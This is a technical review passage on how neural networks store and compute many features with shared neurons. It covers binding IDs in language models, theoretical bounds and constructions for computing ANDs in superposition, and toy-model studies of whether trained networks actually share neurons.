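The head cannot separate the two parts of this number, so both inputs must attend to the same positions. On two synthetic tasks that require looking things up in the right place, DataMUX scored 20% and 6% with just two inputs. MIMOFormer, a transformer by Menet and colleagues, reached 97% and 99% using a form of attention that avoids combining the inputs into one score.

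Ordinary language models have the same restriction. If two computations at one position need information from different earlier tokens, a single attention head can only divide its attention between those tokens and return a mixture. Keeping the information separate at this step requires different heads, even if all later processing uses shared neurons.

MIMOFormer lost more accuracy when its MLPs processed mixed inputs than when only attention did, which suggests that computing nonlinear functions on mixed signals is harder than storing them. Across five tasks with long inputs, a one-layer version averaged 60.9% with single inputs and 59.9% when it mixed two inputs in attention only. With four inputs, the average was 56.4% if the MLPs handled each input separately and 47.8% if they processed the mixture too. The loss varied widely by task. Accuracy on text classification fell by only 2 points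 from the single-input level, but accuracy on nested arithmetic fell from 39% to 19%.

These networks also had to learn to work with mixtures. DataMUX failed to train until Murahari and colleagues added a warm-up task in which it had to reproduce the words of the mixed sentences. *RevMUX* (2024) leaves an already trained language model unchanged, but still needs adapters to mix the inputs and separate the outputs. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) reached eight images per pass, with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71% on CIFAR-100, again with a purpose-built system. These results show that one set of weights can process several inputs at once, but not that a language model trained on ordinary text learns to do so.

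### How language models tag what belongs together

Language models learn a form of binding, but the best-understood version adds tags instead of multiplying by keys. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B short texts about where people live, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked it which city each person lived in.

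They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, or binding ID. The activation at a country's token is then roughly

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ is the tag of pair $k$. People's names get matching tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts. They added it at one country and subtracted it at the other, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the names' tags had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Using random vectors instead of the tag differences had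 almost no effect.

Adding tags works only because each name and country has its own token position. In a single vector, the green square and blue circle would become

$$(u_{\text{green}} + b_1) + (u_{\text{square}} + b_1) + (u_{\text{blue}} + b_2) + (u_{\text{circle}} + b_2)$$

and swapping the colours would still not change the sum. Additive tags can therefore tell a model which position to read from, but they can't separate two objects that share one residual stream.

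The tags seem to record the order in which a prompt introduces things. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes this order, and changing the activations there changed which attribute the model retrieved. Another result from Feng and Steinhardt is compatible with this. When they altered the model's position signals so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers barely changed, apparently because the order was already part of the activation by then.

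*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that in long lists, the order signal was reliable at the beginning and end of the context but blurred in the middle. The models also used the content of the paired word (finding "pie" through "Ann") and a more direct pointer to the answer.

The number of pairs a model can keep apart varies widely. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) listed names with assigned tasks, added distracting text and asked about one name. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall fell halfway to chance ranged from 3 to at least 24, the most the test allowed. Size alone didn't explain the difference. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed between 3 and 6 pairs, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 24.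 The study also compared the geometry of the models' representations but did not establish a mechanism, so it is unclear whether overlapping tags caused the failures.

### Two objects on one token

A single token that carries information about two people is the closest case to two computations in one residual stream. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) looked for this in Qwen3-32B, using prompts that described eight characters one after another. Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes on activations at the ends of sentences. While the model processed the description of one character, the probes could recover that character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's as well.

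The probe weights for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 across traits. The model therefore seems to have separate slots for the same feature in two roles, which is one possible solution to the binding problem. These slots don't work quite like the keys in MIMONets, where a key applies the same transformation to every feature. The pattern of similarities among traits differed between the slots, so no single rotation turns one into the other.

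The model used the second slot only for some purposes. Suppose the prompt says Alice is tall and then describes Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey patched activations at Bob's tokens to change what they encoded about Alice. This influenced the answer to "Who came after Alice?", and a similar steering experiment influenced whether the model reported that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But the patching had practically no effect on whether the model said anyone was tall, or whom it named as the tall character. For those questions, the model used Alice's own tokens.

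Bogdan and Lindsey then tested sentences that make it hard to put each relation on a different token: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here the word "food" has to carry two relations, one with each person. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at completing statements about who prepared or consumed what, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each relation can attach to a different name. The difficulty therefore seems to come from putting two relations on one token rather than from the number of facts.

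Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest models tested, usually answered correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey could see only the models' outputs, so they could not tell whether these models keep two usable bindings on the same token or avoid doing so.

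## How shared neurons can compute many functions: constructions and limits

Nearly orthogonal directions let a network store many features in one vector. Storing a feature only requires that a later component can read it. Computing means producing a new feature, such as "the text is French and mentions a price", from features already in the vector. This takes a nonlinear function, and in an MLP only the neurons provide one. If every such function needed its own neuron, an MLP layer could compute only as many new features as it has neurons.

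Computation in superposition gets around this limit by sharing neurons among functions that are rarely active together, so the network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a setting with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

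A network can still compute far fewer features than it can store, since storage capacity can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for several broad classes of functions, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ of them. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million, up to a constant factor.

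### One neuron for one AND

If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 computes their logical AND:

$$\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = y = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A network that has computed the AND of each pair of inputs can get any other logical function of a pair with a weighted sum. For example, $x$ OR $y$ is $x + y$ minus the AND, and "exactly one of the two" is $x + y$ minus twice the AND.

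With $m$ features there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so a network with one neuron per pair needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer shared neurons can compute all the ANDs, as long as at most $s$ features are active on any input. For each AND, a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must give its value with an error below $\varepsilon$ on every such input.

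### All pairs from random groups

Their construction has two steps:

1. Each neuron reads a random group of features. Every feature joins the group with a small probability $p$ and gets a weight of 1, and the neuron's bias is −1. The neuron therefore outputs the number of active features in its group minus one, or zero if none is active.
2. To read the AND of two particular features, average the outputs of all the neurons that read both of them.

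With 1,000 features, 40,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$, each neuron reads about 50 features, and any two features have about 100 neurons in common. If only those two features are active, all 100 neurons output 1 and their average is 1. If the only active features are one of these two and an unrelated one, the average should be 0, but about 5 of the 100 neurons also read the unrelated feature and output 1, so the average is 0.05.

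With $s$ active features in total, the average readout is

$$\begin{aligned} 1 + (s-2)\,p &\quad \text{if both features of the pair are active} \\ (s-1)\,p &\quad \text{if one is} \\ \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s(s-1)\,p^2 &\quad \text{if neither is} \end{aligned}$$

For $s = 5$, these values are 1.15, 0.20 and about 0.02. A threshold of one half separates the true AND from the other two cases, and the network uses 40,000 neurons instead of 499,500.

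Some pairs do worse than this average. There are hundreds of millions of ways to combine a pair with a third feature, and by chance a few of these third features will share many more than 5 of the pair's 100 neurons. Protecting even the unluckiest pair takes more neurons. Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons, so that every pair has about $\log^4 m$ neurons in common. For a fixed $s$, the error is then at most about $\log^4 m/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes

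$$d \approx \frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

neurons. In the long run this grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. At realistic sizes it is less impressive. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million features. If the hidden constant is 1, an error of 0.1 takes 2.5 trillion neurons, while one neuron per pair takes only half a trillion. The theorem is useful for how the cost grows, not as a design for a network of any size in use today.

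### When the inputs already overlap

So far, each input feature had its own entry in the vector. In a residual stream, features share dimensions, so reading any one feature also picks up interference from the others, typically of size $1/\sqrt{d}$ when only a few features are active. Here $d$ is the width of both the stream and the layer. A neuron that reads many features adds up many of these errors.

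The size of this noise follows from a short calculation. Leaving out logarithmic factors, each neuron reads $pm \approx m/\sqrt{d}$ features. If the errors have random signs, their sum has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{d^{3/2}}}$$

The noise stays small only if $d$ is well above $m^{2/3}$. For a million features, $m^{2/3}$ is 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues give $m^{2/3}$ as their main result, although their theorem for a single layer gives a smaller width, about $\sqrt{m}$. The calculation supports $m^{2/3}$ for random groups of this kind.

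Clean inputs also matter because computing with features requires a gap between "present" and "absent" that is larger than the noise. Hänni and colleagues show that it isn't enough for some readout to be always higher when a feature is present than when it is absent, however small the gap. For example, if the inputs are points in a square, and one feature means "in the right half" and the other means "in the upper half", each feature meets this weaker condition. But no MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND readable at every point in the square. Near the dividing lines, a tiny step can change the AND from false to true, and there is a limit to how fast the layer's output can change.

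### Removing noise between layers

A single layer can leave some noise in its results, but the next layer takes those results as input and adds up their errors. Each layer can multiply the error it receives, so the total error can grow exponentially with depth.

The previous lower limit on average overlap concerned feature directions that the network also uses for reading. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the same limit on interference applies when the network reads along different directions, provided it reads each feature at full strength, so a better linear readout doesn't solve the problem. The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's exact strength from deciding whether it is on or off. With more features than dimensions, a threshold can make the on-or-off decision perfectly, even though no linear readout can recover exact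 strengths without error.

Hänni and colleagues use this in what they call error-correction layers. Two ReLU neurons make a step that ignores small errors:

$$\text{step}(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - 3\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

The result is exactly 0 for $x$ below 1/3 and exactly 1 for $x$ above 2/3, so 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. Adding several steps makes a staircase that rounds numbers to the nearest integer.

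The layer has more features than neurons, so features must share staircases. The layer assigns each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ positions and writes +1 or −1 at each one if the feature is active. The correct value at every position is then a whole number, so rounding to the nearest integer from −2 to 2 completely removes any noise below 1/3. The features still overlap in their new directions, which leaves an interference of about $\sqrt{s/d}$, but the rounding has removed the errors from earlier layers.

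The correction can fail if the incoming noise exceeds 1/3 at some position, or if three or more active features share a position and push the sum beyond 2. A few such collisions do little harm, because each feature has many positions. The proof assumes that $s$ is below about $d^{1/3}$, or 21 for a width of 10,000, which keeps the collisions rare enough.

A network can imitate a deep Boolean circuit, a stack of layers of simple logic gates, by alternating AND layers with correction layers. According to Hänni and colleagues, a network of width $d$ and depth $2L$ can imitate any such circuit with $L$ layers of about $d^{1.5}$ gates each, if only a few gates in each layer are active. The exponent has the same origin as $m^{2/3}$. The noise at each position stays below the rounding limit only while the number of gates is below about $d^{1.5}$. For a width of 10,000, that means about a million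 gates per layer, before logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. Shi and colleagues note that its proof is still a sketch.

### The cost of specifying functions

The lower bound from Adler and Shavit comes from counting rather than from noise. Suppose that one architecture has to be able to compute any function in a family, depending on its weights. Two different functions need two different settings of the weights, since the same setting always gives the same outputs. With $B$ bits of weights there are only $2^B$ settings, so for a family $\mathcal{F}$ the network needs at least

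$$B \ge \log_2 |\mathcal{F}|$$

bits for nearly every function in it.

In the simplest family they consider, the network receives $m'$ features and has to return them in a particular order, without computing any logic on them. Specifying one of the $m'!$ possible orders takes $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which grows like $m' \log m'$. For 1,000 features, that is about 8,529 bits. At 8 bits per weight, this requires at least 1,067 weights, so a single square layer needs at least 33 neurons. The same lower bound applies to a network that computes $m'$ chosen ANDs, because its outputs can also come in $m'!$ orders.

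In general, Adler and Shavit's lower bounds for computing $m'$ features are

$$\text{parameters} \gtrsim m' \log m', \qquad \text{neurons} \gtrsim \sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

The bound on neurons follows from the bound on parameters because a layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ weights. It assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. The bound on parameters applies to any activation function and pattern of connections. It also holds if the network is wrong on a constant fraction of the test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. In that case, the proof uses only functions that differ on so many inputs that no single network can match two of them within the allowed error.

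If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and the network computes at most half of all possible pairs with few mistakes, Adler and Shavit still get a lower bound of about $m'$ bits. This bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor, but computing still takes more resources than storing.

They also describe a network that nearly meets the bound, using about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. In its basic form, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. The layer reads the two relevant inputs and adds both to every neuron in that set. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond only if both inputs are active. The next layer averages over the set, writes the result in a fresh random code and applies a threshold. After the threshold, every value is exactly 0 or 1, so any number of these layers can be stacked without errors building up.

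Output channels work badly for an input that takes part in more than about $m'^{1/4}$ ANDs, because it activates neurons in too many channels. Each input above this limit instead gets one reusable set of neurons, similar to the random groups of Hänni and colleagues. Pairs with one input above the limit and one below it need a mixture of the two methods. For inputs that take part in more than $\sqrt{m'}$ ANDs, this mixture also needs a neuron that turns it off when two such inputs are active together, because the noise would otherwise overwhelm the signal.

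### Why computing every pair can cost less

The two papers seem at first to contradict each other. A million features form about 500 billion pairs. By the $m^{2/3}$ result, about 10,000 neurons can compute the ANDs of all these pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. But for 500 billion outputs, $\sqrt{m' \log_2 m'}$ is about 4.4 million.

There is no contradiction because the lower bound concerns a family of functions, and "all pairwise ANDs of these million features" is one fixed function. Specifying the only member of a family takes $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Adler and Shavit state that their bound does not apply to any particular function. Their count for unordered outputs also shows this, since there are many ways to choose half of the pairs but only one way to choose all of them.

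Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair of features readable. The readout adds the outputs of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. These contributions cancel on average when only one of the features is active, but when both are, the same-sign neurons respond more strongly because their inputs vary more and the ReLU cuts off the negative half.

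The readout, which is different for each pair, determines which AND is extracted, and the random weights contain no information about that choice. If a later layer uses certain ANDs in certain places, it must have weights that select them, and the counting argument applies to those weights. A probe for an AND could succeed even on a random layer, which is another reason not to take a successful probe as proof that a model uses a feature.

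The lower bound does apply to deep circuits, because the network must be able to imitate any circuit of a given size, which is a large family. The construction satisfies this bound. For a million gates per layer, the bound requires at least about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants, and the construction uses about 10,000 before logarithmic factors.

### Packing whole networks into a larger one

Computations much larger than a single gate can also share neurons. Suppose that $T$ small networks, each with $w$ neurons per layer, must fit into one large network with $D$ neurons per layer. If $Tw$ is greater than $D$, the small networks cannot all have separate neurons. The large network can represent each neuron of a small network with several of its own neurons, each of which also serves other small networks, and average over these copies to recover the value. This requires that only a few of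 the small networks, $z$ out of $T$, are active on any input.

For example, suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer and each small network has 10. If the small networks shared no neurons, 1,000 of them would fit. Suppose we try to fit 10,000 small networks instead and run two of them at a time.

The first version of this construction, from 2024, spread the small networks over random overlapping directions. It worked for one layer, but its error estimate for several layers was wrong. An active network leaks a little of its signal into the inactive ones. An inactive network receives no proper input, but its weights are still there, and they process the leak as if it were one. In the next layer, the results from thousands of inactive networks leak back into the active ones. Without a way to suppress it, the noise grows by a factor of about

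$$\sqrt{\frac{Tw}{D}}$$

per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the networks have to share neurons. In the example the factor is about 3.2. A leak of 0.045 in the first layer becomes noise of 0.14 in the active networks in the second layer, 0.45 in the third and 1.4 in the fourth. By then it is larger than a signal of strength 1.

A 2025 correction fixed this by keeping inactive networks off. Each small neuron is assigned a small set of large neurons, and the sets of any two small networks overlap in at most one neuron. The construction also requires that a small leak not switch on the neurons of an inactive small network. A large neuron that serves only inactive networks then outputs exactly zero, so the leak spreads no further.

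Some noise still gets through, because the neurons of an active network have to stay open for its signal. In layer $l$, from the second layer onwards, the typical error in an active network is about

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{z\,T w^2}{D^2}}$$

In the example this is still 0.14 in the second layer, but only 0.20 in the third, and it doesn't reach 1 until layer 51. The network also has to reshuffle the sets from layer to layer, because the small networks' errors would reinforce one another if the same ones were neighbours in every layer.

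The large error first appears in layer two, so it does not occur in a toy network with a single hidden layer. An experiment on such a network could show that neurons are shared but reveal little about how a deep network controls noise.

The formula also agrees with the counting argument. The small networks together have $Tw^2$ weights per layer, and the large network has $D^2$. The repaired construction works only if $Tw^2$ is well below $D^2$, so the number of small networks it can hold depends on how many weights the large network has rather than how many neurons.

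### Many circuits held, few active

All of these constructions hold far more circuits than they can run on any one input. The table gives the limits without constants or logarithmic factors, except in the row for chosen ANDs.

| Construction | What it holds | What may be active at once | Effect of more activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups for all pairs | $m(m-1)/2$ ANDs | A fixed number $s$ of features | False ANDs appear |
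| Deep Boolean circuits | $(d/s^2)^{1.5}$ gates per layer | $s$ gates in each layer | Capacity falls as $1/s^3$ |
| Chosen ANDs with output channels | $(n/\log n)^2$ ANDs | 2 inputs | $v$ active inputs need about $v\,2^v \log m$ times as many neurons |
| Packed small networks | $(D/w)^2/z^2$ networks | $z$ networks | Active networks corrupt each other's neurons |

In the example with 40,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$, when $s$ features are active, a pair with only one active feature gives an average readout of $(s-1) \times 0.05$. With more than 11 active features, this average exceeds one half, so a fixed threshold of one half typically gives true for an AND that is false. A wider layer can use a smaller $p$. If every pair still shares 100 neurons, a layer four times as wide can use half the $p$, which allows roughly twice as many active features.

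In deep circuits, the number of gates a network can hold falls faster as more gates are active. Doubling the number of active gates cuts it by a factor of eight. At a width of 10,000, the formula gives 15,625 gates per layer when four are active, but only 8,000 when five are. With five active, a network with one neuron per gate would hold more gates per layer (10,000) and have no interference.

Adler and Shavit's network is the most limited by the number of active inputs. They proved that it works for two active inputs and extended it to three by running many copies in pairs. They assign each input at random to one copy in each pair. For any two of the three active inputs, some copy receives those two without the third and computes their AND correctly. A detector turns off any copy that receives all three. The same method works for $v$ active inputs, but the number of copies grows as $v\,2^v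 \log m$. The factor $v\,2^v$ is 10,240 for ten active inputs and about 21 million for twenty. If the hidden constants are 1, a network computing a trillion ANDs would need fewer than one neuron per AND only with at most six or seven active inputs.

For packed networks, the limit follows from the overlaps. Let $S$ be the number of copies of each small neuron. Each of the other active networks can disturb at most one copy, so in the worst case $z - 1$ of the $S$ copies are wrong. More copies would help, but no two large neurons may appear together in the sets of two different small networks, and this gives

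$$T\,S(S-1) \le \frac{D}{w}\left(\frac{D}{w} - 1\right)$$

With 10,000 small networks in the example, $S$ can be at most 10, so five other active networks could corrupt half of a neuron's copies. A large network that holds fewer small networks can give each neuron more copies and run more small networks at once. When more than roughly $\sqrt{D/w}$ networks are active, or about 32 in the example, the guarantee covers no more networks than would fit if each had its own neurons.

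These limits apply to different quantities. Packing limits the number of active small networks, which could be just two for a model that works out a sum while it copies a sentence. The constructions built from ANDs instead limit the number of active features or gates. If each of the two computations keeps 20 features active, $s$ is 40, far more than the deep-circuit construction can handle at a width of 10,000. Packing does better here partly because it puts neurons from the same small network on different neurons of the large network, so features that are often active together don't interfere.

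The limits also come from particular constructions and their proofs. Adler and Shavit's lower bounds already hold when only two inputs are active, and they don't rise with the number of active inputs, so another design might handle many more active inputs without needing exponentially more resources. All of the logic constructions assume that features are either on or off, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks is sparse.

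Real feature directions may also allow fewer features to be active at once than random directions do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of directions, including many from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into a few active features at a time. They calculated how many features can be active before no linear readout and threshold can reliably detect some feature in the set. All 40 sets reached this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The worst-placed feature in each set determines the limit, so typical features may stay detectable with more features active.

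Researchers designed the weights in all of these constructions or chose them at random, but *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small trained network that appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

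## Whether trained networks compute with shared neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues published a toy model that seemed to have learned to compute with shared neurons, but its success turned out to have another cause.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

The network had one layer of 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features. Most features were zero on any given input, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

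If no neuron is shared between functions, 50 neurons can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and none of the other 50. A feature whose function isn't computed has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower than this, as if it were using the same neurons for several functions.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the improvement to a side effect of the network's design. The neurons received the 100 features through a fixed random matrix $W$, which gave each feature its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried the resulting vector past the neurons to the output, where the transpose of $W$ turned it back into 100 numbers. The target was $\text{ReLU}(x) + x$, and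 the residual connection was supposed to supply the $x$.

But random directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection supplied $W^\top W x$ instead. The neurons had to make up the difference, which changed their own target to

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W^\top W$$

The matrix $M$ has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, so each feature's target contains a small amount of every other feature.

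This mixing term gave the network a way to lower its loss without sharing neurons. A layer of 50 neurons can serve only 50 independent directions in the 100-dimensional space of features. If the target is just $\text{ReLU}(x)$, all directions matter equally, so the network gains nothing by favoring some. The mixing term makes the target stronger along some directions, so the network can concentrate on those. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read and wrote within the 50 directions that $M$ strengthened most.

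When they removed $M$, the network no longer beat the 0.083 baseline on sparse inputs. When they made $M$ larger, the loss fell until the entries reached a typical size of about 0.03. They also took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term. The loss immediately returned to the baseline, so the low loss depended on the mixing term itself, which had not merely helped training find a solution with shared neurons.

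The explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues also derived weights from $M$ alone, and these beat the baseline but did not match the trained network.

### Why the error measure matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the latter of whom had also worked on the critique, revived the toy model in July 2026. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, they removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly $\text{ReLU}(x)$. When trained on the usual squared error, the network still computed half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Ignoring half the features would have given a loss 28 times as high. The network also computed all the features with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8.

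The researchers attribute this to higher powers penalising large errors more heavily. A simplified calculation shows why this favours sharing. Suppose that a single feature is active with strength 1. Half the time, a network that serves half the features makes an error of 1, and otherwise it makes none. The network with shared neurons returned about 0.81 of an active feature's value, so it misses by 0.19. The feature also leaks into the other 99 outputs, and the lower limit on interference that Borobia and colleagues proved implies a typical leak of at least 0.08.

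| Solution | Error in the active feature | Leak into each other output | Average sum of squared errors | Average sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve half the features | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share neurons among all | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.006 |

With squared error, the 99 small leaks add up to more than the occasional large error, but with the fourth power they add almost nothing, because 0.08 to the fourth power is about 0.00004.

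No choice of weights can bring the average sum of squared errors below 0.5 in this case, because the layer can handle only 50 directions. A network that shares its neurons evenly can at best match that by returning every feature at half strength. When several features are active, a negative feature in such a network can also switch off neurons that a positive one depends on. Training on squared error therefore does not favor sharing.

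The calculated advantage of the shared solution under the fourth power is about 90 times, but the measured advantage is 28 times. Part of the difference probably arises because the leaks are uneven in the real network and the fourth power is sensitive to the largest ones.

Language models are trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. This loss differs from both of these measures, so we cannot predict from the toy model whether a language model's computations share neurons. The toy model does suggest that the answer depends on how the loss weighs many small errors against a few large ones.

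### The code the network learned

The weights from the features to the neurons fall into two groups, near 0.34 and near −0.02. Each feature has large weights to only 5, 6 or 7 of the 50 neurons, and this set of neurons is its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

When a feature is positive, it switches on the neurons in its codeword, and the output weights recover the feature from this pattern. The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). A pseudoinverse is the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. Two codewords share only about half a neuron on average, so most of a feature's neurons are usually free of interference from any one other feature.

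To test the role of the codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the activity that one feature produced in its own neurons and placed it on the neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. The second feature had the strongest output for every such pair. The strongest output therefore depends on which neurons are active, rather than on exactly how active each one is.

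Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and one for the scale of the output weights. A network built from this description has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. The particular codewords hardly matter as long as they overlap little. Codewords designed to have five neurons each and as little overlap as possible gave 1.12 times the trained loss, while random ones, chosen without trying to reduce overlap, gave 1.90 times.

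The remaining gap comes from details that the researchers only partly understand. The large input weights vary, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But when they designed a code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the best weights still varied almost as much. The output weights also differ from the pseudoinverse in small ways that lower the loss.

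This network does run several functions in one pass. Each feature is active 2% of the time, so when one feature is active, at least one other is also active in about 86% of cases. The low loss therefore covers many cases where the layer computes two or more functions at once. However, a ReLU of one feature is about the simplest nonlinear function, and a single-layer network never has to stop errors from building up. The researchers leave open whether a deeper network would develop anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues. They also trained a version with 500 neurons and 1,000 features. It spread its error fairly evenly over the features, but they did not check whether it used codewords.

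### How much better than random the learned code is

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on this kind of task, with up to 400 neurons, and measured how well a linear readout could separate the features. In the networks with 50 neurons and 100 features, training on the fourth power of the error brought interference to within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum, while training on squared error left it at more than 18 times the minimum.

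The first of these results is weak evidence of efficient learning, because an untrained network with random weights was already within 2% of the minimum average interference. A code can also reach that minimum and still be unusable. For example, every feature in it might have exactly the same direction as another feature, and no readout can tell two such features apart.

A more useful measure, which Borobia and colleagues also applied to published sets of directions, is how many features can be active before some feature becomes undetectable. For 50 neurons, this number was 4 after training on the fourth power of the error and 3 for random weights. For 400 neurons and 800 features, it was 10 after the same training and 8 for random weights. In networks trained on squared error, some feature became undetectable as soon as two were active, or even one, because ignored features have almost no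 direction of their own.

So training improved the code, but random weights already provided most of its capacity. The advantage of training also shrank as networks grew, from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400 on the finer scale that Borobia and colleagues used. They trained every network for the same number of steps, so the largest ones may have needed more training. Their measure also treats features as on or off, whereas the networks learned from features with continuous values.

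### Learning every AND at once

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main network had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Every neuron read every input and contributed to every output, whereas theory would suggest that each neuron reads only a small random group of inputs.

Each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in no discernible pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on which weight they give to each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups respond as follows:

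| Active inputs | A: both weights 0.1 | B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | C: both weights −0.25 | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND of the two inputs. An active third input adds 0.1 to some neurons and −0.25 to others. The readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons in each group.

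The network kept this arrangement even when Newgas gave it enough neurons to assign one to each pair. Spreading every computation over the whole layer apparently gave a lower error than separating the computations. But the arrangement depended on sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

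The difference from the theoretical construction is partly due to network size. Hänni and colleagues connected each neuron to a fraction $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ of the inputs, which is small only in very large networks. With $m = 100$ inputs and $d = 1{,}000$ neurons, the fraction is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so their construction would also connect each neuron to most of the inputs. Size does not explain the negative weights, since the construction uses only weights of zero and one.

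Newgas limited the number of neurons but not the number of weights. The readout has about 10 million weights, far more than a layer inside a language model could use to read 1,000 neurons. Newgas treats the readout as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs. Shi and colleagues caution that decoding a function from a layer does not show that the network learned a particular construction's mechanism.

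### A code that fails rarely instead of slightly

In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer ReLU network whose input was a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens. The network had to assign equal probability to each of those tokens and none to the rest of the vocabulary, which was much larger than the width of the network's residual stream.

The network again learned a binary code, with a small set of neurons for each token. It seems to work like a Bloom filter, a data structure for recording which items are in a set. Each item in the set switches on a few positions in a list, and the filter counts an item as present if all of its positions are on. The filter never misses an item, but it occasionally counts an absent item as present because other items have switched on all of its positions.

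In the trained network, the hidden layer largely removes the difference between positions switched on by one token and positions switched on by several. The output weights then measure how much of each token's code is on. The network gave an absent token about as much probability as the correct tokens when other tokens had switched on every position in its code, but far less when one position was still off.

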